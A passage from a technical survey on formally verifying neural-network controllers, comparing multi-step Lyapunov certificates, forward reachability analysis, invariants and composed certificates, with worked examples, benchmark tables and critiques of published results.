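In the scalar example from the earlier sections, g(x) = 0.5x + x³ with V(x) = x², proving the one-step condition on [0.2, 0.6] took nine boxes. With M = 2 and weights of 0 and 2, only the value of V after two steps counts, so the condition becomes V(g(g(x))) < V(x).

The upper end of the interval, 0.6, moves to 0.516 and then to about 0.395. On the whole interval, the lower bound is therefore 0.0400 − 0.1563 = −0.1163, which is inconclusive. After one split, the bound on [0.2, 0.4] is 0.0400 − 0.0226 = 0.0174 and the bound on [0.4, 0.6] is 0.1600 − 0.1563 = 0.0037. Both are positive, so three boxes are enough.

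The proof is easier because V has had more time to fall. At most 74% of its starting value remains after one step and at most 43% after two, and this wider margin allows looser bounds. The next table extends the calculation, keeping all the weight on the last step. The third column multiplies the number of boxes by M, for the case where a single pass through the graph is enough. The fourth multiplies it by M(M + 1)/2, for the case where every copy of g needs its own pass.

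| M | Boxes | Work, one pass per box | Work, one pass per copy of g |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 18 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 10 |

The four-step proof takes less than half the work of the one-step proof if each box needs one pass, but if each copy needs its own pass, none of the longer horizons takes less work than M = 1. The total also rises and falls as M grows, because boxes can only be split in half, so M = 3 needs the same split as M = 2 despite its wider margin.

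### Why it can also rise

That calculation makes the longer horizons look better than they would in a typical verifier, because it treats g as the single formula 0.5x + x³. Both terms rise with x, so interval arithmetic gives the exact range of g on any box. A verifier normally receives the plant, 1.5x + x³ + u, and the controller, u = −x, as separate parts. For a box [a, b] with positive ends, interval arithmetic bounds the two separately and places the next state between 1.5a + a³ − b and 1.5b + b³ − a.

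The overestimate compounds with each step. On a narrow box around x, the true width of the range changes by a factor of 0.5 + 3x² per step, while the computed width changes by a factor of 2.5 + 3x². At x = 0.3 these factors are 0.77 and 2.77, so the true range shrinks while the computed range grows.

With these looser ranges, the same halving procedure gives the opposite result. The one-step condition now takes 17 boxes on [0.2, 0.6], and the two-step condition takes 23. Since the two-step condition uses two copies of g per box, the work rises from 17 to 46. For the same system and the same V, going from M = 1 to M = 2 can therefore cut the number of boxes by two thirds or raise it by a third, depending only on how well the bounds keep track of x. Linear bound propagation usually falls somewhere between the two cases.

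A longer horizon can raise or lower the number of boxes needed, and the change is larger in systems with more state variables. If the error of a bound is proportional to the width of the box, halving the error means halving every side, which takes 2ⁿ times as many boxes in n dimensions. For linear bounds on smooth functions, the error shrinks with the square of the width, so the factor is 2^(n/2). If a longer horizon doubles the error relative to the margin, the number of boxes therefore grows by a factor of 2 to 4 for a two-variable pendulum and 8 to 64 for a six-variable quadrotor. If it halves the error relative to the margin, the number of boxes falls by the same factors.

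How much the margin widens depends on the weights. If V falls by 10% at every step, the one-step margin is 10% of the current value. With M = 2 and weights of 0.4 and 1.6, the weighted average is 17.2% below the current value. With M = 3 and all the weight on the last step, it is 27.1% below. Putting weight on early steps narrows the margin, because V has fallen less by then.

These calculations hold the controller and V fixed. Training them can use up the extra margin by enlarging the region. Once the condition holds at a state, the training loss has no further effect there, while the penalty for a small region keeps pushing the boundary outwards.

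### The experiment with one, two and three steps

Long and colleagues measured the effect on three systems from Yang and colleagues. They trained the controller and V together for M = 1, 2 and 3 and verified the results with α,β-CROWN. Their training loss replaces the one-step condition in Yang and colleagues' loss with the multi-step condition and penalizes any of the M future states that leaves the box. They used gradient search to find counterexamples during training. All the networks use leaky ReLUs, which have a small positive slope where an ordinary ReLU is flat, and all three systems use a time step of 0.05 seconds.

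- The pendulum has a mass of 0.15 kg, a length of 0.5 m and a torque limit of 6 newton-metres. Its box is [−12, 12]², with an area of 576. The controller has four layers of width 8, and V is a network with layers of width 16, 16 and 8.
- The path-tracking vehicle follows a circle of radius 10 m at 2 m/s with a steering limit of 0.84. Its box is [−3, 3]², with an area of 36. The controller has the same architecture as the pendulum's, and V is quadratic.
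- The quadrotor moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Each rotor can produce up to 1.25 times the aircraft's weight. Its box has a volume of about 2,714. The controller has two layers of width 8, and V is quadratic.

The weights for M = 2 were 0.4 and 1.6 on both two-variable systems. For M = 3 they were 0.3, 1.5 and 1.2 on the pendulum and 1.2, 1.2 and 0.6 on path tracking. Long and colleagues measured the volume of each certified region by drawing a million random points from the box, counting those with V at most ρ, and averaging ten such estimates. The next table gives these volumes and the gains and shares calculated from them.

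| System | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 | Gain, 1 to 2 | Gain, 2 to 3 | Share of box, M = 1 | Share of box, M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 | 78.9% | 16.8% | 7.4% | 15.6% |
| Path tracking | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 | 7.4% | 2.2% | 60.6% | 66.5% |
| Quadrotor | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 | 6.0% | 3.7% | 3.8% | 4.2% |

The pendulum's certified area more than doubles between M = 1 and M = 3, while the other two regions grow by about 10% in volume. In six dimensions, a 10% increase in volume is equivalent to stretching a region by only 1.6% in every direction. The pendulum's increase is equivalent to a 45% stretch.

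On every system, the second extra step adds less certified volume than the first. If the gains kept shrinking by the same factor, the pendulum's certified area would level off near 98. But three points are too few to tell whether a curve levels off or keeps rising slowly, so they are little help in predicting results at M = 5 or M = 10.

The weights may also partly explain why the second gain is small for path tracking. The average look-ahead is 1.8 steps with both the M = 2 weights (0.4 and 1.6) and the M = 3 weights (1.2, 1.2 and 0.6). For a V that falls by 10% per step, the margin is about 17% in both cases. Moving to M = 3 therefore adds a third copy of g to every calculation without increasing the average look-ahead. On the pendulum, the average rises from 1.8 steps to 2.3.

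#### Are the gains real?

Theory predicts some growth in certified volume. A one-step certificate remains valid for larger M when the weights average exactly 1, so the networks trained with M = 1 would also have passed the tests for M = 2 and M = 3. The best achievable volume therefore can't shrink as M rises above 1. If the volumes differed only by chance, they would increase with M on a given system one time in six, and on all three systems one time in 216.

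However, that calculation assumes an equal number of attempts at each horizon. Long and colleagues chose the weights for M = 2 and M = 3 by grid search, training with several sets of weights and keeping the best. M = 1 has only one sensible weight, so it needs no search. Keeping the best of several runs raises the result even if the longer horizon has no effect. In the five-seed tests that accompany the two-stage method described earlier, the quadrotor volumes from Yang and colleagues' method had a standard deviation of 20% of their mean. With that much scatter, the best of five runs is on average about 23% above the mean, more than twice the quadrotor's 10% gain between M = 1 and M = 3. A fair control would train as many networks at M = 1, with different random seeds, and keep the best.

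The ten repetitions average out the error in measuring the volume of one trained region, and that error is already tiny, at roughly 0.2 for the quadrotor. They don't measure how much the region would change with a new training run.

The one-step results raise a larger doubt, because they differ greatly from what other researchers obtained with nominally the same method. On the pendulum with the same box and torque limit, Long and colleagues report a one-step area of 42.87, while Shi and colleagues report 239 for Yang and colleagues' one-step method, over five times as much. Even the M = 3 region, at 89.59, is much smaller than 239 and less than a fifth of the 505 that CT-BaB certifies with M = 1.

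The quadrotor result differs in the opposite direction. Its one-step volume of 103.26 is 31 times the 3.29 that Yang and colleagues' method produced earlier with the same thrust limit and state ranges. It is also nearly twice the 54.39 of CT-BaB, whose box is twice as large. Initial controllers, training settings and luck could all contribute to differences of this size. Differences between one-step training runs can change the certified volume far more than adding two steps to the proof. The published areas for path tracking agree better, at 18.27 and 24.06 for Yang and colleagues' method and 21.81 to 23.93 here.

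The doubling on the pendulum is the best evidence that a longer horizon helps, although selection alone could produce it if runs varied very widely. Pendulum runs do vary that way; Wu and colleagues' areas for the same torque limit had a standard deviation of 31 around a mean of 61.

#### Verification time

Long and colleagues report that verification takes longer as M grows. They attribute this to having to bound several intermediate states and their weighted combination, which makes the bounds more complicated and leads to more branching. Both the time per box and the number of boxes increased. The widening margin did not compensate for the looser bounds in these networks.

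The larger regions probably also add to verification time. Outside the certified region, the verifier only has to show that V(x) ≥ ρ, which doesn't involve g and often succeeds on large boxes. Inside it, the verifier has to prove the full multi-step condition. On the pendulum, the certified region grew from 7.4% to 15.6% of the box. Some of the extra time therefore comes from certifying a larger area, and would also arise with a one-step certificate for a region of the same size.

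Long and colleagues trained new networks for each horizon, so their times can't separate these causes. Verifying one fixed pair of networks at M = 1, 2 and 3 would separate them. Any networks that pass at M = 1 are suitable, since they also satisfy the longer conditions. Even then, three horizons on three systems would not establish whether time grows linearly, quadratically or exponentially in M, because the three can look alike over such a short range. For example, M(M + 1)/2 gives 1, 3 and 6, while growth by a factor of 2.5 per step gives 1, 2.5 and 6.25.

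### Why the weights are constants

Learned weights that change from state to state would make formal verification much harder because of what they do to the bounds.

With constant weights, the average of the future values of V is a linear combination, so averaging them adds no error to a backward pass. Learned weights make each term a product σ_i(x_k)·V(x_{k+i}) of two uncertain quantities, and the verifier has to replace every product with linear bounds of the kind α,β-CROWN uses for multiplication. At the centre of the two ranges, such a bound is off by a quarter of the product of their widths. If σ_i lies between 0.5 and 1.5 on a box and V(x_{k+i}) lies between 0.2 and 0.6, the error is 0.1, which may exceed the total margin at that state. There are M such products, and the ReLUs in the weight network also need bounds.

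Grid search avoids the problem but only works for short horizons. All the weights that Long and colleagues list happen to be multiples of a tenth of their total. A grid with that spacing and no zero weights has 9 combinations for M = 2, 36 for M = 3 and 84 for M = 4, and each requires retraining the networks. A coarser grid requires less training but may miss the useful weights.

Gradient descent could instead train the constant weights along with the networks, and the weights would then be frozen before verification. The verifier would still receive only constants, as it does after a grid search. This would remove the main obstacle to tuning weights for M = 5 or M = 10, though the graph would still be deeper.

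The choice of weights also determines how much V may rise along a trajectory. The bound on V in the previous section implies that the pendulum weights allow V to rise up to about fivefold in the first step when M = 2, and about tenfold when M = 3. For path tracking, the limit falls from about fivefold when M = 2 to 2.5-fold when M = 3. The M = 3 condition there is stricter about the first step, so it isn't simply a weaker version of the M = 2 condition. Putting more weight on the early steps keeps temporary excursions smaller but narrows the margin.

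### Horizons of 15 and 20, checked by sampling

In the sampled tests from the previous section, Long and colleagues found no violations among 10,000 states for the swing-up pendulum (M = 15) or 1,000,000 states for the cart-pole (M = 20). They tested three pendulum controllers, each trained with a different algorithm, and two cart-pole controllers. A third cart-pole controller failed to stabilise the system from some starting states, so no valid certificate could cover the whole state space.

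One network produces the correction to the value function, and another produces the weights. Each has three layers of 64 neurons. The last operation of the weight network forces the weights to average exactly 1. Training took about 40 minutes for the pendulum and four hours for the cart and pole on a workstation with one NVIDIA RTX 4090.

A sampled check takes little computation because it needs only ordinary simulation. It requires M evaluations of g per state, so the work grows in proportion to M. The total is 150,000 evaluations for the pendulum test and 20 million for the cart-pole test. Because the check simulates individual states, it has no ranges that could widen. A proof at M = 20 would have to bound 20 copies of the controller in sequence on every box.

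If N independent random states all satisfy the condition, one can say with 95% confidence that the share p of all states violating it is below 3/N. This is known as the rule of three. It holds because the chance that all N states pass is (1 − p)^N, which is close to e^(−pN) when p is small, and is therefore about 5% when p is 3/N.

The limit is 0.03% of the state space for the pendulum and 0.0003% for the cart and pole. The pendulum's state space covers one full turn and angular velocities up to 8 radians per second in either direction, an area of about 100. The limit of 0.03% is therefore an area of about 0.03, or a square 0.17 radians by 0.17 radians per second. If the condition failed throughout a region of that size, a test of 10,000 states would miss it about one time in 20.

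The 3/N limit holds only if the states are independent draws from the distribution used to define p, here uniform over the state space, and the certificate is final before the test. If someone trains on the violations and tests again with the same states, a clean result no longer supports the limit. The limit also applies to each certificate separately, so the chance that at least one of five certificates exceeds its limit can be higher than 5%.

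The 3/N rule limits the share of states that violate the condition, but not the share of trajectories that pass through one. The convergence proof applies the condition again each time V returns to a lower value, so it needs the condition to hold at many states along a single trajectory. These states are not spread uniformly, because a weak motor forces the pendulum through a limited set of swings. Trajectories from very different starting points can pass through the same narrow part of the state space just before the pendulum reaches the top. If the patch of 0.03 lay there, the certificate would fail to cover a large share of the starting states, even though almost every state satisfied the condition.

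The tests excluded a ball around the equilibrium, with a radius of 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart and pole. Even a perfect result outside the ball would show only that trajectories come close to the equilibrium, and a further argument would be needed to show that they converge to it.

### Choosing M in practice

Simulation gives a quick lower limit on M for a given V. V must return below its starting value within M steps, so M must be at least the longest return time found when simulating from many states. An M that meets this limit may still fail, because the weighted average may be too high even if V returns on time from every sampled state.

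If V already falls at every step in simulation but the verifier runs out of time, the problem is loose bounds or a thin margin. A longer horizon widens the margin but also deepens the graph, so it may make verification harder, as in the example where the number of boxes rose from 17 to 23. Training on the verifier's own bounds, as CT-BaB does, reduces the looseness directly and keeps M at 1. In the published figures, replacing Yang and colleagues' training with CT-BaB multiplied the certified volume by 2.1 on the pendulum, 1.1 on path tracking and 16.5 on the quadrotor. Going from M = 1 to M = 3 multiplied it by 2.1, 1.1 and 1.1, so CT-BaB gave a much larger gain on the quadrotor and about the same gain on the other two systems. The two changes can be combined, since the bounds for a multi-step condition are also differentiable.

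If V must rise temporarily, the length of a time step matters as much as the number of steps. The three-step pendulum proof covers 0.15 seconds. At 0.01 seconds per step, covering the same time requires M = 15, with 15 copies of the controller in the graph. A high-rate controller therefore gains much less from each additional step of the horizon.

As verification time grows, a proof may not finish within the verifier's time limit. α,β-CROWN stops after 360 seconds by default, though users can change this. If the time per box grew linearly and the number of boxes stayed the same, a proof that takes 80 seconds at M = 1 would take 240 at M = 3 and finish within the limit. With the layer-by-layer ranges and p = 4, it would take 624 seconds, so the program would report "unknown" instead. Since a certificate for M = 1 is also valid for longer horizons, a user can train and verify at M = 1, save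 the result, and continue training the same networks at M = 2. If the longer proof doesn't finish, the one-step region is still certified.

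## What happens when sets of states are propagated forward instead?

A longer certificate horizon requires the verifier to check several steps ahead from every state in the region. Reachability analysis instead starts from a chosen set of states and encloses the states they can reach after one step, two steps and so on. It stops when the enclosure lies inside a small region that a Lyapunov function already certifies.

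### From a starting set to a certified region

Let X₀ be the starting set and Ω the certified region. Starting from X₀, the program computes sets X̂₁, X̂₂ and so on, each containing g(x) for every x in the previous set. Suppose X̂_N lies inside Ω.

Then X₀ lies inside the region of attraction. A trajectory that starts in X₀ is in X̂₁ after one step, in X̂₂ after two, and in X̂_N after N. It is then in Ω, so it converges to the equilibrium. V need not fall during the first N steps; the enclosures only have to stay where the plant model is valid.

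In the scalar example, g(x) = 0.5x + x³, the first certificate covered only |x| ≤ 0.6. Because g is increasing, the ends of an interval map to the ends of the next one. Starting from |x| ≤ 0.7, the bound shrinks to 0.693, 0.679, 0.653, 0.605 and then 0.525 (rounded up), which is inside the certified region. Five steps therefore extend the proof from 85% of the true region of attraction to 99%.

Covering the last 1% of the region takes many steps. A trajectory from 0.707, just inside the edge at √0.5, needs 11 steps to get below 0.6. Near the edge, each step roughly doubles the trajectory's distance from it, so halving the uncovered gap takes about one more step, and no finite number of steps N covers the whole region.

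The program can also work backwards from Ω to find states that g maps into it. In the example, this gives |x| ≤ 0.650 after one backward step and 0.677 after two. The computed set must now be an inner approximation, because including a state that doesn't reach Ω would invalidate the proof. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) gives a procedure for computing such approximations over several steps. It splits the sets into smaller parts to improve the result, particularly when the inner approximation would otherwise be empty.

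### Why enclosures grow

Suppose a closed loop in the plane rotates every state by 45 degrees and shrinks its distance from the origin by 10%. The initial set is an upright square with half-width 1, centered on the origin, and each reachable set is enclosed in an upright box. After one step, the true set is a tilted square whose corners lie on the axes, 0.9 × √2 ≈ 1.27 from the origin, so the smallest upright box around it has half-width 1.27. The next step starts from that box, including corners that no trajectory visits, and enlarges it by a factor of 1.27 again.

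| Steps | Half-width of the true set | Half-width of the enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 1.62 |
| 4 | 0.66 | 2.62 |
| 6 | 0.53 | 4.25 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 11.16 |

After ten steps the box is 32 times as wide as the true set and has 1,024 times its area. Researchers call this growth the wrapping effect. The box will never fit inside a small certified region, even though every state moves closer to the origin at every step. A one-step check with squared distance as V proves convergence.

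Bounding the controller separately from the plant makes enclosures grow too. In the scalar example, it turns |x| ≤ 0.7 into |x| ≤ 2.1 after one step.

### Bounding several steps at once

The program can avoid wrapping the set at every step by treating several steps as one function. Two steps of the rotating system turn the square by 90 degrees and shrink it by 19%. The result is an upright square again, so the enclosure is exact and the growth disappears. The literature calls this symbolic reachability, and the one-step version concrete reachability. *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* (2025) describes the choice as either applying a one-step bound T times or computing a single bound on a graph with T copies of the dynamics. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) describes the same trade-off for sets computed backwards.

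Each extra copy makes the problem larger, as with the multi-step condition. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) calls scalability the key challenge of the symbolic approach, and makes each program smaller by leaving out the parts of the system that cannot affect the variable in question.

A compromise is to mix short and long queries. *TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) automates the choice. Its program bounds one step from the starting set, then two steps from the same set, then three, until it estimates that a longer query would exceed the time budget. It then covers the remaining steps in jumps of about the longest length that fit the budget.

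The next table gives their results for a car with two controllers, run on an Apple M2 Pro processor. The error is the total volume of the enclosures divided by the total volume of boxes drawn around a million simulated states, so 1 would be ideal.

| Controller | Method | Error | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 neurons | One step at a time | 37.7 | 10.3 |
| 100 neurons | Mixture chosen by hand | 4.90 | 400 |
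| 100 neurons | Mixture chosen automatically | 3.89 | 117 |
| 200 neurons | One step at a time | 37.9 | 11.1 |
| 200 neurons | Mixture chosen by hand | 5.29 | 378 |
| 200 neurons | Mixture chosen automatically | 4.43 | 131 |

The automatic mixture takes 11 to 12 times as long as the one-step method and reduces the error by a factor of about nine. For these cars it is about three times as fast as the mixture chosen by hand, though on a pendulum it took only 21% less time.

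### Richer shapes and smaller pieces

A tilted square would enclose the rotating set exactly. Many tools therefore use zonotopes, shapes formed by adding line segments. A linear map turns one zonotope into another without error, but each curved function or undecided ReLU adds new segments, so the description grows with every step.

Hybrid zonotopes extend zonotopes with binary variables and can represent the reachable sets of a ReLU network exactly. In *Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026), the description of the exact set grows in proportion to the number of undecided ReLUs over all time steps. The user can cap how many of these are kept exact. The program scores each undecided ReLU by the area of the triangle that approximating it would add, keeps the highest-scoring ones exact and approximates the rest. A lower cap gives a set with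 a simpler description that covers a larger region.

The starting set can also be split into pieces without introducing new shapes. In the scalar example, suppose the program bounds the plant and controller separately and tries to prove that all states in [0.6, 0.65] reach |x| ≤ 0.6. The proof fails on the whole interval because the enclosure starts growing. It succeeds if the interval is split into three pieces, with [0.6, 0.625] and [0.625, 0.6375] entering after one step and [0.6375, 0.65] after two.

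However, the number of pieces can grow quickly with the horizon. In the rotating system, the width of each piece's enclosure grows by a factor of √2 relative to the true set at every step. Keeping the final error fixed requires increasing the number of pieces along each side by the same factor, so the total number doubles with each added step and grows about 1,000-fold over ten steps.

### Bounding the whole unrolled system

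In *Reachability Analysis of Neural Network Control Systems*, Zhang, Ruan and Xu present DeepNNC, a tool that treats the state at time t as a function of the starting state and searches for its minimum and maximum. It simulates the system from selected starting states and uses a Lipschitz constant to bound the values between them. It then adds a new starting state where the bound is lowest, and stops when the gap between the bound and the best simulated value is small enough. DeepNNC solves a separate problem for each time t, without intermediate enclosures, so errors do not accumulate from one time to the next.

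The DeepNNC paper reports that its tool is on average 768 times faster than ReachNN*, 56 times faster than Verisig 2.0 and 37 times faster than Sherlock, which all date from 2019 to 2021. The ReachNN* average overstates the typical gain. On the first three benchmarks the ratio never exceeds about 270, so much larger ratios on other benchmarks must raise the average.

The bigger problem is the Lipschitz constant, which the tool estimates by multiplying the steepest slope between simulated points by a safety factor. If a steeper part lies between the points, the estimate can be too low and the enclosure can miss reachable states. The enclosure is guaranteed to contain every reachable state only if the constant is a true upper bound. Zhang and colleagues derive such a bound for each control step, but it contains an exponential in time, and the product of the bounds over many steps can be too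 large to be useful. Their method also handles several state variables by nesting one search inside another, so the number of simulations multiplies with each variable.

### The 2026 tool competition

*ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares four reachability tools on 12 benchmarks, using the same hardware. The plants run in continuous time, and in most runs the controller updates the control input at fixed intervals. The table gives proof times in seconds for three of the tools. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which can have curved boundaries. CROWN-Reach uses α,β-CROWN bounds for the network and polynomial enclosures for the plant. JuliaReach uses zonotopes for the network and polynomials similar to CROWN-Reach's for the plant. Where a tool split the starting set uniformly, the number of pieces is in brackets. A dash means the tool reported no proof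 for the full starting set.

| Benchmark | Control steps | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 50 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU controller | 20 | 9.0 | 2.9 (12) | 65.6 (240) |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 20 | – | 67.3 (225) | 824.7 (72) |
| Robot navigation, standard controller | 30 | 411.6 | 134.9 (640) | – |
| Robot navigation, robust controller | 30 | 2.3 | 22.5 (25) | 7.6 |
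| Quadrotor | 50 | 33.4 | 3,465.8 (1,024) | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 | – | – | – |
| Cart with a pole | 500 | – | – | – |

Proof time depends on more than the number of steps. Every tool proves the 50-step cruise-control property in a few seconds, while the 20-step double pendulum takes JuliaReach almost 14 minutes. On the quadrotor, CORA's set shapes need no splitting, and its proof takes about 1% as long as CROWN-Reach's.

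Training matters at least as much as the choice of verification tool. The two navigation controllers have the same architecture and task, but the robust one was trained on sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verifies it about 180 times faster than the other.

The failures follow the wrapping pattern. In the docking benchmark, simulated trajectories look stable, but CORA's enclosure "explodes over time". For the cart with a pole, CORA took 227 seconds to prove the property on a starting set shrunk to 40% of its width in each of the four variables, or 2.6% of its volume. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that updating the control as often as every 0.02 seconds makes the enclosures too loose. The set of solved problems has barely changed since 2025, although JuliaReach now runs about three times as fast on several of them.

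All of these properties cover a fixed period. The cart-pole property, for instance, requires the pole to be almost exactly upright between 8 and 10 seconds after the start. Proving it would not show what happens at 11 seconds, unless the final enclosure also lay inside a certified region.

### Bounded model checking of learned policies

Model checking tests whether a system satisfies a formula about its behaviour over time, such as "the angle stays below ε" or "the lander eventually reaches the pad". Bounded model checking covers only the first t steps. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, apply it to policies with memory, whose output depends on earlier observations as well as the current one.

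The method first propagates bounds one step at a time. If the result is inconclusive, it encodes all t steps in one mixed-integer program, using the bounds to fix as many ReLUs as possible as active or inactive before solving. For example, the output of one small recurrent network is always zero, but the propagated upper bound is 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. The mixed-integer program recovers the exact answer.

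The next table gives verification times in seconds for a lunar lander whose policy has two recurrent layers of 32 neurons. The property being verified is that the lander's tilt is below π/10 after t steps. The second column gives times for an older method that converts the recurrent network into a feedforward one. The timeout was 10,000 seconds.

| Steps t | Older method | Mixed-integer program alone | With bound propagation |
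|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 196.8 | 19.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 440.4 | 28.9 | 14.5 |
| 4 | 1,829.4 | 59.6 | 38.7 |
| 5 | 8,295.2 | 83.5 | 55.5 |
| 6 | timeout | 113.5 | 80.0 |
| 8 | timeout | 340.2 | 211.0 |
| 10 | timeout | 1,783.5 | 453.0 |

From step 5 to step 10, computation time grows by about 85% per step for the mixed-integer program alone and 52% with bound propagation. In Hosseini and colleagues' figures, adding bound propagation makes the program 1.3 to 4.1 times as fast from step 4 onwards, across all three tilt limits they tested. This is less than the gain of around an order of magnitude that they describe for larger t. Gains of 100 times or more occur only in the first three steps, where bound propagation can give the answer without the mixed-integer program.

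For piecewise-linear systems, the bounded problem is decidable, meaning that some algorithm always answers it correctly. Hosseini and colleagues prove that the unbounded problem is undecidable, but they can still settle some cases. To refute "the system eventually reaches the goal", they look for a trajectory that returns to an earlier state without having reached the goal, because such a trajectory repeats forever.

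The printed algorithm checks only whether the set of states at one step overlaps the set at an earlier step. In the scalar example, let the starting set be [0.2, 0.6] and the goal |x| ≤ 0.1. After one step the set is [0.108, 0.516], which overlaps the starting set, so the algorithm would report a failure. But every trajectory reaches the goal, because V falls at every step. To avoid such false failures, the test has to require that the same trajectory visits a state twice. The pendulum experiments start from an uncertain position, so the failures reported there may be false if the code doesn't make this stricter check.

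### Invariants

An invariant can replace unrolling when the question is whether the system stays safe forever. Zhou and Tripakis, in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, use a set I that satisfies three conditions:

- I contains every starting state;
- g maps every state in I back into I;
- every state in I is safe.

The second condition means that I is forward invariant, and checking it takes only one step. Certified sublevel sets are also forward invariant when M = 1, but an invariant set doesn't have to be a certified region, since a trajectory can circle inside it forever without approaching the equilibrium.

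Reachable sets sometimes provide an invariant directly. If the set after t steps lies inside the union of the earlier sets, the system can never leave that union. In the rotating system, the exact set after two steps fits inside the starting square, so the square and its image after one step together form an invariant. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) describes a program that bounds several steps at a time until this containment holds or it reaches a step limit.

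Hosseini and colleagues also search in the other direction, starting from the whole state space and applying g repeatedly. They report proofs, each found in 5 to 10 seconds at a search depth of 1, that one policy keeps a pole balanced on a cart forever. As printed, the algorithm succeeds at that depth only if every state in the state space satisfies the property. That is impossible here because the state space includes cart positions up to 4.8 from the centre and the property allows only 1, so these results need checking against the code.

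Zhou and Tripakis take I as given and focus on checking it. They split I into pieces, use a neural-network verifier to bound the controller's output on each piece, and pass those bounds to a general-purpose solver that handles the plant. On nine controllers for a navigation task, each with two layers of 32 to 1,024 neurons, their method took 0.42 to 5.23 seconds. Giving the whole problem to the solver took 40 to 3,002 seconds on three of the controllers and exceeded one hour on the other six. They leave finding I automatically to future work.

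### Composed certificates

An invariant does not prove arrival, and a long journey can be hard to cover with one Lyapunov function. Mandal, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates*, divide the journey into stages. Each stage has its own controller and a function V with constants α > β and ε > 0 such that

- V(x) ≤ β at every starting state;
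- V(x) ≥ α at every unsafe state;
- V falls by at least ε at the next step from every state outside the goal with V(x) ≤ β.

A trajectory that starts where V ≤ β can never enter an unsafe state, because V would have to rise. It must also reach the goal, because V cannot keep falling by ε if it has a lower limit. Each stage's goal is the previous stage's safe region, together with the final goal. The system follows one controller until it enters that region, then switches to the next. Every check involves a single step, so the length of the trajectory doesn't appear in the verification problem.

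The test case was a spacecraft that must dock without exceeding a speed limit that depends on its distance from the target. Most of the trained controllers needed at least 50 steps on average to dock in simulation, which is too many for direct unrolling. A single certificate worked for starting positions up to 3 metres from the target along each axis, but none of five attempts at 4 metres succeeded within 12 hours. A five-stage certificate reached 11 metres, covering over 13 times the area of the 3-metre certificate, and took a little over nine hours.

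The guarantee only loosely limits how long docking can take. Mandal and colleagues use β = 1 and ε = 10⁻⁷, and fix V at −10 in the goal. If V never goes below −10, the proof for a single stage allows up to 110 million steps. The proof also covers the spacecraft only until it reaches the docking region, a square with sides of 0.7 metres, and doesn't show that it stays there.

### Choosing between propagation and a Lyapunov function

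A Lyapunov proof covers every state in a sublevel set for all time and, when M = 1, contains only one copy of g. But someone has to find a suitable V, and usually has to train the controller with it. Propagation works on an existing controller and needs V only near the equilibrium. It also bounds the time needed to enter the certified region and shows where the system can be at each step, which matters if there are obstacles. Each new starting set needs another run, however, and the enclosures may grow too large before they reach the certified region.

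Combining the two works well for controllers for which a simple V must rise temporarily, such as one that swings up a pendulum. The multi-step condition requires a single M and V that work at every state in the region, while propagation allows each piece of the state space to take as many steps as necessary.

The competition's single-pendulum benchmark allows a rough estimate of the computing time. CROWN-Reach propagated a starting set with an area of 0.035 through 20 control steps in 0.65 seconds. The swing-up pendulum's state space has an area of about 100, so covering it would take roughly 2,900 sets of that size, or about half an hour if each took 0.65 seconds. It would probably take longer, because a swing-up needs more than 20 steps of that length and small differences between starting states can grow during the swing. Trajectories that start near the edge of the region of attraction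 would take longest, and some pieces there would remain unproved.

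## How far do the tools reach as the number of state variables grows?

The half-hour estimate for the swing-up pendulum depends on the pendulum having only two state variables. Cutting each axis of a box into k parts gives kⁿ smaller boxes in n dimensions. Ten parts per axis gives 100 boxes for a pendulum, 10,000 for a cart with a pole and a million for a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane. A quadrotor flying freely in three dimensions has 12 state variables, which gives a trillion boxes. A processor that bounds a million boxes per second would take one second for the planar quadrotor and about 12 days for the free-flying one. With 20 parts per axis, those times would grow to about a minute and 130 years.

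Branch and bound does better than a uniform grid because it cuts only where the bounds are loose. An early version of *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (CT-BaB; Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024) compared the two on the planar quadrotor. Training on a fixed grid of 65 million boxes, only about 20 parts per axis, produced a region with a volume of 0.08 that failed verification. Splitting only the difficult boxes during training took 34 million boxes and produced a verified region with a volume of 54.39. The result also depended on which side of each box was cut. Always cutting the longest side produced a region of 0.0095, which also failed verification.

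Larger networks also slow verification, but less than extra state variables do. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026), in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, verified continuous-time controllers for systems with two to eight state variables. For the cart with a pole, verifying the decrease condition took 13 seconds when V had one hidden layer of 128 neurons and 78 seconds, six times as long, when it had three. With one hidden layer, moving to the planar quadrotor, which has two more state variables, multiplied the time by 38. The two systems also differ in other ways, so not all of that increase comes from the dimension.

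### Worst-case hardness

Some of this difficulty is unavoidable. Suppose n yes-or-no variables must satisfy m clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Deciding whether a solution exists is NP-complete, and every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case. A ReLU network with a single hidden layer can encode this problem:

- Each input x_i ranges from 0 to 1, and "not x_i" counts as 1 − x_i.
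- Each clause scores the smaller of 1 and the sum of its terms. If the sum is s, the score is 1 − ReLU(1 − s).
- Each variable incurs a penalty of x_i − ReLU(2x_i − 1), which is zero only at 0 and 1.
- The output is the sum of the scores minus the sum of the penalties.

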